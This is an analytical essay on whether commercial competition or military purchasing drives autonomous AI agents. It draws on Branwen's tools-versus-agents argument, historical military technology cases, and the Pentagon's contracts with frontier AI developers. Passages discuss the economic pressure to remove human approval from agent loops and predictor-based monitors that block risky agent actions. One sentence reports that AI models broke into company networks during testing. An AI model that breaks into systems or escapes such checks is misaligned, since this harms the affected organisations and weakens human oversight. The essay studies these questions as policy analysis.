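Adopting the CSIS proposal would bring general-purpose models under the directive. If planning software counted as an autonomous weapon, it could need senior review before development, before fielding, and again whenever its algorithms changed substantially. Frontier developers replace their models several times a year. They could freeze the military version, which would strengthen the product barrier, or they could build the testing and audit records that reviewers want into every release, so that any new model was ready for review. The second approach would give civilians better-tested models as a result of the weapons rule.

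The technical barrier also fails for planning and intelligence work, which consists largely of reading and writing, the tasks language models are built for. Containment is hardest in cyber work, because the directive explicitly excludes it and general models already have the relevant skills. OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Military and civilian defenders also use much of the same software, so a tool that finds flaws for one is useful to the other.

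People who hold the containment view can still defend it for planning and intelligence work. An officer who wants an agent to search twenty databases and draft a summary wants roughly what an insurance analyst wants. If so, military demand adds little to what a much larger group of civilian customers already asks developers for. People who argue this way concede that the barriers between military and civilian AI don't hold for most office work, and rely instead on civilian customers having wanted the same thing first.

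## The view that commerce leads and the military follows

If an insurance analyst and a planning officer want much the same agent, orders from insurers alone might be enough to get it built. People who think commerce leads go further and hold that competition between companies produces autonomous AI by itself, and that armed forces then buy the results. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy partly supports this view. It describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". It tells the department to imitate the way commercial developers compete, and to put new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. The department therefore expects the public to have each model first. But the strategy was meant to make officials adopt commercial AI faster, which gave the department good reason to stress commercial leadership.

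### Why tools tend to become agents

The fullest economic argument for this view is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could be both useful and safe if it remained a tool. In Karnofsky's account, the software first calculates which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores the possible routes but doesn't drive the car.

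Branwen accepts that people can build tools, but expects agents to outcompete those tools. Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process becomes when only one part of it speeds up. If a person takes up a fraction h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. However large s gets, the speedup never exceeds 1/h. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so making the program faster can at most double the speed of those decisions.

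The same calculation for a coding agent shows why the pressure grows over time. Suppose an agent runs 40 commands that take five seconds each, and a programmer takes 15 seconds to approve each one. The task takes 800 seconds, and dropping the approvals would make it four times faster. If a better model needs only half a second per command, the task still takes 620 seconds, but dropping the approvals would make it 31 times faster. The programmer is no slower than before, but approvals now take up about 97% of the time instead of 75%. Branwen concludes that companies may eventually replace the person with an AI even if it is worse in other respects.

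People may also contribute less as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where people played in partnership with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Once a machine reaches that point, keeping a person in the loop makes decisions less accurate as well as slower.

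Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within 1 percent of the possible range. Choosing temperatures at random would take on the order of 100 tests. A system that chooses each test based on the last result can halve the remaining range every time and finish in seven. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman after playing against itself.

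Finally, Branwen gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can decline to act whenever acting wouldn't help. As Branwen acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also covers only performance on the task, and an agent's actions can do damage that a tool can't.

The argument about intelligence is weaker than the economic one. Language models get much of their ability from pretraining on a fixed collection of text, which involves no actions in the world, so agency could be a thin layer on top of a large predictor. But the economic argument would still hold, because agents would be cheaper to build if a developer with a good predictor only had to add that layer. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* likewise explains that developers are building agents now because they make business sense and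 users want them. Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report on Branwen's reading list, argues that specialised tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

Finance offers some evidence that commercial pressure is enough to produce autonomous systems without military demand. Trading firms took people out of individual decisions because faster trades made more money. In 2012 a faulty program at one of these firms, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in under an hour, before the staff could stop it.

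Branwen, however, names "free markets or military uses" together as settings that penalise a lack of agency. On this account, military demand pushes in the same direction as commerce, but could still matter where commerce is held back. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. A hospital that worries about lawsuits may wait years to adopt them, while an army that worries more about losing a battle may not. If the army's experience then reassured the hospital, military demand would have led the hospital to adopt agents sooner.

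### How general-purpose technologies reach armies

The historical case for commercial leadership comes mainly from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review by Wellisz (2024), Ding's 2024 book argues that countries become powerful by spreading general-purpose technologies across many sectors rather than by dominating a few leading industries. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other technologies before it delivers its full benefits. Electricity is the standard example, and many people expect AI to be another.

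*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) applies this idea to armed forces. The civilian economy has many more uses for a general-purpose technology than an army does, so most of the improvement happens there. An army that wants the benefits has to accept commercial standards and compete with companies for staff. Before 1898, every US military electrification project preferred direct current, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current. As the cost of maintaining separate power systems for military posts rose, the military eventually adopted the civilian standard in its coastal forts. Staffing was also a problem, because in the years before the First World War an Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

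Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic electrical firms, and it had some success with electric mines. But it couldn't electrify broadly, because Russia's civilian electrical industry was weak and depended on foreign parts. The Russian navy came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, a narrower technology that relied less on civilian industry, so general backwardness is a less likely explanation for the gap in electrification. The comparison also suggests that military demand alone can't easily drive a general-purpose technology.

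Electricity may be an unusually favourable case for this view. Like the steam engine, it began commercially, but Ding and Dafoe note that military investment helped start some other general-purpose technologies. The view may therefore describe a technology's later development better than its origins. Ding and Dafoe also point out that autonomy is a distinctive feature of some AI systems, which limits the comparison with electricity.

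Their study is further limited here because it traces how a civilian technology changed armies and doesn't examine whether armies changed the technology. The coastal forts show that a military buyer may give up its own standard when a separate one costs too much. But an army could adopt a commercial model in full and still ask its developer for fewer approval steps, which cost little to vary between customers.

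### What a military agent shares with a commercial one

Agent tools are a good test of the claim because both kinds of customer buy them. Most of these tools repeat the same cycle:

1. The software sends the model the task, a record of what has happened so far, and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as "run the tests in this folder".
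3. The software checks the request against its permission rules, and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person.
4. If the request passes, the software runs it and adds the result to the record.
5. The software sends the longer record back to the model, which makes another request or declares the task finished.

A person authorizes commands at step 3, but changing one line in a settings file may let a whole class of commands run without that approval.

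Automatic checks at this step are also expensive. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate in which a model predicts the consequences of each proposed action and sends risky actions back for revision. On office-style digital tasks, all four agents followed safety rules better with the gate, but three completed less of their work. Average use per task rose 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to about 850,000. Since customers usually pay by the token, even a company with no military customers has good reason to want fewer checks.

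A military version of a commercial agent can use the same model and the same cycle. The tools differ most. A commercial coding agent reads a software project, whereas the agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network read intelligence and operational systems. The same mechanism can also apply different permission rules. A bank might require a person to approve payments, and a military command might require a person to approve a proposal before it goes to a weapons crew.

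Some of the military-specific software comes from people working beside its users. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical experts prototyped the apps during the Iran war with staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. People can normally build an app on top of a model without the model's developer having to change it.

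Changes to the model are harder to assess. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, mentions early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". Tuning could mean further training or little more than standing instructions, and either would probably leave the civilian model unchanged. The migration away from Anthropic is more revealing, because if the Pentagon can replace one company's model with another's within months, the model is an interchangeable commercial part. The strategy calls for this interchangeability, with systems whose components the military can replace "at commercial velocity".

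This division of parts supports the view that commerce leads, but any repair a military customer needs in the shared cycle would probably reach every other customer too.

### The order of releases

The main public announcements since 2024 put commercial agents first:

| Date | Commercial agents | Military programmes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cognition announces Devin, a coding agent | |
| October 2024 | Anthropic lets its Claude model operate a computer's mouse and keyboard | |
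| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator, which uses a web browser | |
| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, a coding agent | |
| March 2025 | A start-up founded in China releases Manus, a general-purpose agent | The Pentagon announces Scale AI's Thunderforge contract |
| May 2025 | OpenAI releases a coding agent called Codex | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI adds an agent to ChatGPT | The CDAO makes awards to four frontier developers |
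| December 2025 | | GenAI.mil opens |
| January 2026 | Anthropic previews Cowork, an agent for office work | The strategy includes Agent Network and Enterprise Agents |
| October 2026 | | Thunderforge is in use at two commands |

Thunderforge, the planning project led by Scale AI, appears to be the furthest along of the military agent programmes. *Media Monitor* (2026) cites a Breaking Defense item saying that the US Pacific and European Commands are using the system. According to the item, planning teams in tests by an unnamed defence research organisation completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. The item promotes a Scale AI e-book, so this is best treated as the vendor's figure. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the same e-book, applies the figure to all planning time,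 although mission analysis is only one stage of planning. If the figure is right, 64 percent of the original time remains, and by Branwen's reasoning, whatever part of that is human work will become the next target as the agents get faster.

GenAI.mil is a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The strategy calls for it to serve three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels. However, giving staff access shows little about how many have changed the way they work. Ding and Dafoe make a similar point when they warn against counting an army as electrified because it has bought one dynamo. They thought the military effects of AI might take until around the 2050s to develop fully, and the Pentagon's quick purchases of AI since then don't by themselves show that this estimate is too slow.

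The strategy gave Agent Network and Enterprise Agents six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration. In late June, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool that closely matches the Pentagon's description of Agent Network, and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a "playbook" for building and deploying agents in office work. It is unclear whether either project had moved from demonstrations to routine use by late 2026. Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, describes how a counter-drone task force outside these projects is using agents to help work out what to buy.

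The dates rule out the simple explanation that these programmes gave companies the idea of building agents. Three large American products or previews came before the Thunderforge contract, and Devin came a year before it. The maker of Manus had no Pentagon contract, yet it released an agent that carries out long tasks unattended in the same month that Thunderforge was announced. This is what one would expect if better models were the common cause, but Manus ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, so it wasn't independent of the American developers.

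The date of a first contract is also an unreliable guide to when military influence began. The Pentagon had to describe what it wanted and compare bids before it could award the Thunderforge contract, so interested companies knew about the requirement before the award was announced. Companies can also build for customers they hope to win. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, a year before it released Operator. That doesn't show that OpenAI designed Operator with military users in mind, which seems unlikely for a browser that books restaurant tables.

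The larger gap is that a product's first release reveals little about how it developed afterward. Suppose a company's 2024 agent stops for approval every ten steps. An army becomes a customer in 2025 and wants it to run for 500 steps, and by late 2026 the civilian version can do so too. Commerce clearly led in creating this agent, but the army may have determined how often it stops. The company could also have made the change for other reasons, for example because programmers had grown used to approving everything. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, one would need to know when and why each developer relaxed its permission settings.

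User numbers support the view that commerce leads. If a developer had 300 million civilian users, adding all three million Pentagon personnel would make the military only about 1 percent of the total. Yet a small customer can have a large effect on a feature if it specifies exactly what it needs and nobody else has strong views. The commerce-first view therefore explains why AI agents exist better than it explains how much they do without asking permission.

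### Whether an AI that doesn't act would satisfy either market

If both markets reward agents, a safer kind of AI must meet some of the same demand to spread. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a non-agentic design called Scientist AI. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with a system that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities, so they indicate uncertainty. The researchers suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions of agents, and support research on how to build more powerful AI safely.

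A follow-up paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explains how training might keep such a system from acquiring goals. The data would record most text as someone's claim rather than as fact, so the system would learn to explain people's aims without adopting them. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happened after someone used it, so it wouldn't favor predictions that steer events. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It sets out requirements for preparing the data but doesn't supply a finished method.

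This design could meet part of the military demand. An officer who wants to know the chance that a supply route will stay open for two days needs a forecast with a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. But a forecast can't shoot down a rocket or steer a jammed drone, and the design would need other software to collect the data for a staff officer's plan. It could likewise meet only part of the commercial demand. A drug company might pay for better hypotheses, but a software company that buys a coding agent wants the code changed.

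Checking other agents is therefore the more promising market. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. In the 2026 version of the design, the system compares the predicted odds of harm if the agent acts with the odds if it waits, and blocks the action when the difference between their logarithms exceeds a threshold. If the chance of harm is 0.1 percent when the agent waits and 1 percent when it acts, the odds rise about tenfold, a difference of about 2.3 in natural logarithms. The system would block the action at a threshold of 2 but allow it at a threshold of 3.

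An automatic check of this kind could satisfy buyers who want speed, because nobody has to wait for a person. It could also make human approval easier to remove. A manager nervous about letting an agent run overnight might agree if a trustworthy predictor monitored it, and a commander might reason the same way. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how well the predictor performed compared with a tired person clicking "approve".

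Zhao and colleagues' results are discouraging for now. When agents could choose whether to consult a prediction, safety scores on digital tasks fell for two of the four models. Corrupted predictions could still produce safety gains, which suggests that the agents weren't really using the predictions' content. But Zhao and colleagues used ordinary language models as predictors, and a working Scientist AI might forecast harm better. Buyers would still have to accept an added call to a second system before each important action.

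Military buyers would also have trouble defining harm. A hospital and its software supplier can agree that an agent must not delete patient records. But a targeting agent helps people kill on purpose, so an army would have to exclude harm to intended targets from the definition and then decide how much risk to everyone else to accept. An army that controlled the limit on that risk could raise it until the check rarely stopped anything.

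Buyers could also modify the predictor. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent, "maybe for military or economic purposes", simply by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. The same cycle turns a language model into a coding agent. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, and its guarantees don't prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to keep favoring more agentic systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution.

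No buyer has yet had to choose. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's admiring account, *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is meant to be a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, so even LawZero is starting with a product for customers who already use agents.

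## Earlier technologies that military buyers shaped

It is too early to know how military customers will have changed frontier models in twenty years, but machine tools, microchips and driverless cars are old enough to study. In each case, American defence agencies wanted something that few civilians would yet pay for, and historians can compare it with what civilians later bought. A fourth case, a 1980s AI programme, received far more money than the driverless car contests but had much less effect on civilian technology.

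### Machine tools and the machinist

A machine tool cuts metal into shape, and in the 1940s it usually needed a skilled machinist to guide it. Engineers developed two main ways to automate the work. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and replaying the tape made copies. With numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements mathematically from the blueprint, so the machinist's skill mattered less. EBSCO suggests that managers were not fully satisfied with record-playback partly because it made a good machinist more valuable.

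Noble (2011) argues in *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, that numerical control won because it suited the Air Force and factory managers, who both wanted command over production. In his view, competing methods were equally promising but lost because they left control with skilled workers.

The Air Force's purchases are the best evidence of military influence. It had paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop numerical control, but toolmakers showed little interest because the returns were uncertain and they knew little about electronics. In 1955 the Air Force rewrote a programme for stockpiling machine tools. It ordered 63 numerically controlled machines and the conversion of 42 older ones, when only three such systems existed. It put the machines in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. According to Noble,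 toolmakers then quickly took up the technology.

The Air Force also wanted to move production between factories during a war, so it needed machines that all accepted the same instructions. The aircraft industry settled on punched tape and on APT, a programming language from MIT that required a large IBM computer. An industry committee found that a rival system, Alwac, might be cheaper for small firms because it ran on smaller computers. But the Air Force funded APT, and government agencies later made the latest version a condition of contracts. Air Force Lieutenant General Clarence Irvine was pleased that APT would "do away with the services of many technicians and machinists", though he expected it to create other work for them.

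The numerically controlled machines that civilian shops bought were mostly simpler than the Air Force's. The Air Force's machines could steer a cutter along a continuous curve, such as the surface of a wing, but many shops only needed a machine that moved to a set position and drilled a hole. These simpler machines had no Air Force programme behind them, yet in the 1960s they outsold the continuous kind roughly ten to one. In 1971, aircraft and related firms still owned well over 90 percent of the continuous machines. Numerically controlled tools of all kinds made up less than 1 percent of machine tools in use in 1973.

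Noble's own figures suggest that the Air Force shaped aerospace factories much more than civilian ones. It may also have held civilian technology back. Inventors had already thought of the simpler machines, but these reached the market only after development had concentrated on the Air Force's kind for a decade.

In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows doubted that numerical control generally took skill away from workers. Kuttner, who ran a tool company, accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but said those firms had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. Kuttner argued that the same technology made work in small shops more skilled. Fallows, a journalist who had reviewed the book, admired its historical account but thought it overstated its general claim about automation.

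Later evidence partly supports Noble on jobs. NBER's *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation* reports that between 1970 and 2010, computer-controlled tools led to more jobs for college graduates and fewer for people with a high school education or less. But these tools were not widely available until the late 1970s, two decades after the Air Force's order, so the effect is hard to attribute to the military.

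Historians also disagree about whether military work damaged the toolmakers. *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* (Finegold, Brendley and colleagues, 1994) reports that by the end of the 1980s American firms produced less than half as much as their Japanese and German rivals. Scranton (2009), in *The shows and the flows*, concludes that military contracting was not the main cause of the industry's decline. For example, new materials had let customers replace metal parts with plastic ones, and many toolmakers had specialised in serving carmakers. The pattern of orders supports his conclusion. The National Academies put the Pentagon's direct share of domestic machine tool orders in 1978 at about 3.5 to 4 percent, against 28 to 30 percent for the car industry, although defence contractors also placed their own orders.

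### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on a single chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding, though the company apparently had only military customers in mind, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988). Private companies were sceptical. IBM, the chipmakers' largest private customer, decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. Then in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

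| Year | Federal purchases ($ million) | Other purchases ($ million) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The federal figures include NASA and other civilian agencies, so the military's own share was lower. The figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. Federal purchases grew every year, but their share fell because other buyers increased their spending more than thirtyfold between 1964 and 1968.

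The early orders helped civilians mainly by making chips cheaper. Chipmakers waste less of each batch as they gain experience. If every doubling of total output cut the cost of a chip by a quarter, ten doublings would bring it down to about 6 percent of the original. Federal agencies paid high prices for the first units, which made it worthwhile for companies to start production. They also wanted a second supplier for each part, so know-how spread between companies. Robert Noyce, then an executive at Fairchild, a leading chipmaker, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of research spending. His position gave him an interest in praising the arrangement.

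The military also influenced what chips are made of. Early transistors used germanium, which works only in a fairly narrow temperature range. Military buyers needed a wider range and were a major source of demand for silicon, which most civilian chips later used too. Chipmakers would probably have adopted silicon eventually anyway, because it is better suited to integrated circuits. Few civilians needed chips that resist radiation, so those remained a speciality.

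The military lost influence as its share fell. Slomovic explains that commercial firms became reluctant to make military chips, which had to pass special reliability tests and stay in production for a weapon's whole life. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very fast chips for its own use, and the cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part, partly because secrecy rules might have kept it from selling the results, and developed advanced chips with its own money.

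### The DARPA Grand Challenges

In its defence act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The act referred to "remotely controlled technology", which would have allowed a soldier to drive from a distance. DARPA organised races for driverless vehicles with a stricter rule, which required the vehicles to be fully autonomous throughout.

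DARPA (2006) reported the early results to Congress. In March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a 142-mile desert route, and the best covered about seven miles. In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile route chosen to resemble a military supply run. Five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize with an average speed of 19.1 miles per hour.

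The third contest, in November 2007, moved to streets with traffic, and Carnegie Mellon University won it. Vehicles had to complete a simulated 60-mile supply mission while merging, passing other cars and obeying traffic laws, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

DARPA spent about $9.8 million on its 2005 contest for driverless vehicles, including the prize, but bought none of the vehicles. It barred teams from charging their costs to government contracts, and Stanford's team had support from sponsors such as Volkswagen's research laboratory. DARPA let the teams choose how to complete the task, and they found that it was mostly a software problem. Stanford used machine learning to help its car identify drivable ground.

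People and equipment then moved into civilian work. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson of the Carnegie Mellon team joined him, and the project later became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. Another 2005 entrant, Team DAD, had built a rotating sensor that used 64 lasers to measure distances all around the vehicle. DARPA reported in 2006 that the team was looking for military customers. Velodyne, the company of the team's founders, later supplied many civilian developers of self-driving cars.

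Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a military autonomy requirement passing into a civilian product. DARPA's Norman Whitaker said in Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) that demanding full autonomy would also cover much of the middle ground. Carmakers at the time mostly worked on that middle ground, building features that assisted a driver, whereas Google came to aim for a car that needed no driver. But Google had its own reason for dropping the driver. Around 2013 it found that employees testing a car that still needed supervision stopped watching the road, so it gave up on that version.

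Driverless cars would probably have come without the contests, but later. By 1995 a German group led by Ernst Dickmanns had already driven a Mercedes over long stretches of motorway under computer control, with a person supervising. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2015) says the contests "reenergized" researchers in the field, which suggests that they sped up the work. The military benefited less from the contests it had created, and missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin.

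### Strategic Computing

DARPA had already tried to build a driverless vehicle in the 1980s, as part of a much larger programme called Strategic Computing. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $1 billion on chips, computers and AI software. It planned to combine them in three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

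The vehicle drove along a road at about walking pace in 1985 and later improved, but DARPA abandoned the project before the end of the decade. In their 2002 history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that it did not produce the promised machine intelligence, although some of its parts succeeded. DARPA also supported new kinds of computer and helped customers buy them. Thinking Machines, one of the main suppliers, went bankrupt in 1994 because it had too few other buyers when that support shrank.

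Strategic Computing might have had little civilian effect no matter how DARPA had organised it. Computers were too slow for much of what DARPA wanted, and the commercial market for AI software collapsed in the late 1980s.

The programme's influence may also have been slow to appear. It helped to pay for Carnegie Mellon's early work on self-driving vehicles, and the university later entered all three DARPA races. Few civilian effects were visible in 1993, but by 2010 an observer could have traced a connection from the programme to Google. The longer the delay, though, the harder it is to say that later engineers depended on the earlier work.

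### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Citing the microchip as a military success relies on a biased sample, because unsuccessful projects rarely become famous. Microelectronics had several unsuccessful military projects. In the early 1950s the Navy spent about $5 million on Tinkertoy, a project to shrink and automatically assemble circuits. It worked, but by the time it was finished, better ways of making transistors had left it obsolete. The Army spent $26 million on a different approach, and the Air Force backed another. None of these efforts produced the integrated circuit. A 1977 MIT study that Slomovic quotes found that almost no major semiconductor innovation came directly from a defence-sponsored project.

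In *Beyond Spinoff*, Branscomb, Carter and colleagues (1992) dispute the common belief that military research automatically produces civilian benefits. According to The American Prospect, they write that "very few technologies proceeded effortlessly from defense conception to commercial application." They still think that semiconductors, computers and jet aircraft would have reached civilians much more slowly without the Pentagon, which in their account often deliberately supported broad technologies until commercial markets could take over.

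The microwave oven shows how much work it took to turn a military technology into a civilian product. Branscomb (1990, *Dual-Use Technologies*) recalls in a 1989 talk that the defence company Raytheon was looking for civilian business at the end of the Second World War. An engineer there who tested radar components saw that the heat they gave off could be useful. Raytheon started with expensive ovens for restaurants, then merged with a refrigerator company that knew how to sell to households. The ovens took about 15 years to make a profit.

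The economist Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken are more pessimistic, according to The American Prospect. They argue that defence industries grew up behind a "wall of separation" from civilian markets, and that missiles and electronic warfare produced few civilian benefits. They also see harm in the Pentagon's neglect of industries such as steel and cars, for which it had no comparable policy. Both views could be right about different industries, so it is more useful to ask what distinguishes the technologies that found civilian uses.

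### Conditions for carry-over

| | Military or federal role as buyer | What the agency specified | What civilians took up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Created the early market | The result and much of the method | Mostly a simpler version |
| Integrated circuits | Bought nearly all early output | Mainly performance | Cheaper chips, mostly of silicon |
| Grand Challenges | Bought nothing | The result | People, software methods and sensors |
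| Strategic Computing | Mostly funded research | Military demonstrations on a schedule | Some research, often years later |

According to Branscomb, the direction in which a technology passes between military and civilian use can change as it matures. A new technology is expensive and sells in small numbers, and a government may be almost the only customer. Military work can then shape it. Once civilian sales are large, companies improve the technology for civilian buyers and the military adopts the result. Integrated circuits went through both stages within about two decades.

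Branscomb also believes that military purchases have done more for civilian technology than military research has. Machine tools and chips are good examples, since companies that had shown little interest in the research responded quickly to orders. The Grand Challenges are an exception, because they had a large effect without any purchases. One explanation is that contestants could already see a civilian market far bigger than the prize.

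Detailed specifications seem to make a technology less likely to spread. The Air Force's standards for tape and programming suited aircraft factories, and small shops struggled to afford the machines. DARPA's race rules let teams use ordinary cars and whatever software worked. Branscomb cites software as an example of weak exchange between the military and civilian sectors in the 1980s, because the military preferred its own programming languages. Frontier developers don't have this barrier, since their military and civilian customers use closely related models.

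It also matters whether the same people do the military and commercial work. Hughes used the same engineers for commercial and military communications satellites, and its executives said this helped both businesses. IBM kept its federal work in a separate division that brought in only 2.7 percent of its revenue. Branscomb doubted that the heads of such companies thought much about how their military technology could help their commercial products.

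Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since several of the conditions vary together. But the cases give little reason to expect the Pentagon to shape general-purpose AI as it shaped early microchips, because its first customers were civilian and the military is a late and fairly small buyer.

The conditions can still hold for a single feature. In 1978 the Pentagon's direct orders were a small part of the machine tool market, but its contractors had long been the main users of continuous control. The Pentagon could similarly become the first large customer for a model that works for a week without a link to its developer, even if its orders bring in little of that developer's revenue. Civilians would be more likely to get such a feature if the contract specified only the result, the same engineers worked on the civilian product, and other customers, such as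 mining or shipping companies, wanted it too.

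## How much leverage the Pentagon has over frontier developers

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's award ran for two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. If the others ran equally long, the Pentagon would pay each company an average of at most $100 million a year.

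### What the awards are worth to each company

The best figures are Anthropic's, because the company filed to list its shares in October 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the nine months to the end of September, including roughly $17 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. The award could pay at most 0.15 percent of that in a year.

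Outsiders rely on press reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is the latest sales pace extended over 12 months. It was $50 billion in October, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), and about the same at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

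xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and its results are now mixed with those of other businesses. SpaceX's AI unit had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), out of $14.6 billion for the whole company, the figure in Boucher (2026), in *SpaceX Q3 2026*. But much of the AI unit's revenue is rent. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Anthropic alone is paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power, which at the full rate would be about half of the unit's third-quarter revenue.

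| Company | Annual revenue, or latest pace | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |
| Anthropic | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.15% |
| SpaceX, whole company | $58 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.17% |
| OpenAI | $50 billion (November 2026) | 0.20% |
| SpaceX, AI unit | $30 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.33% |

These shares are far smaller than the 94 percent of integrated circuits that federal agencies bought in 1963. OpenAI and Google have since signed further agreements with the Pentagon, which may be worth more. But even $1 billion a year would be 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue and about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's.

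Government work is also a small part of Anthropic's business. Before its dispute with the Pentagon, the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, about 0.7 percent of its third-quarter revenue pace. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's models by then, but the earlier forecast suggests that the share would have been small anyway.

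The awards mattered more when the companies signed them. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2025 at only $1.2 billion, so $100 million a year was then about 4 percent of its sales. xAI's award may have remained noticeable for longer. *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (Axios, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI unit, which also includes the social network X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace the award was worth up to 3 percent of the unit's revenue, and a larger share of what xAI earned without X. If the award money influenced any product, it probably did so early on.

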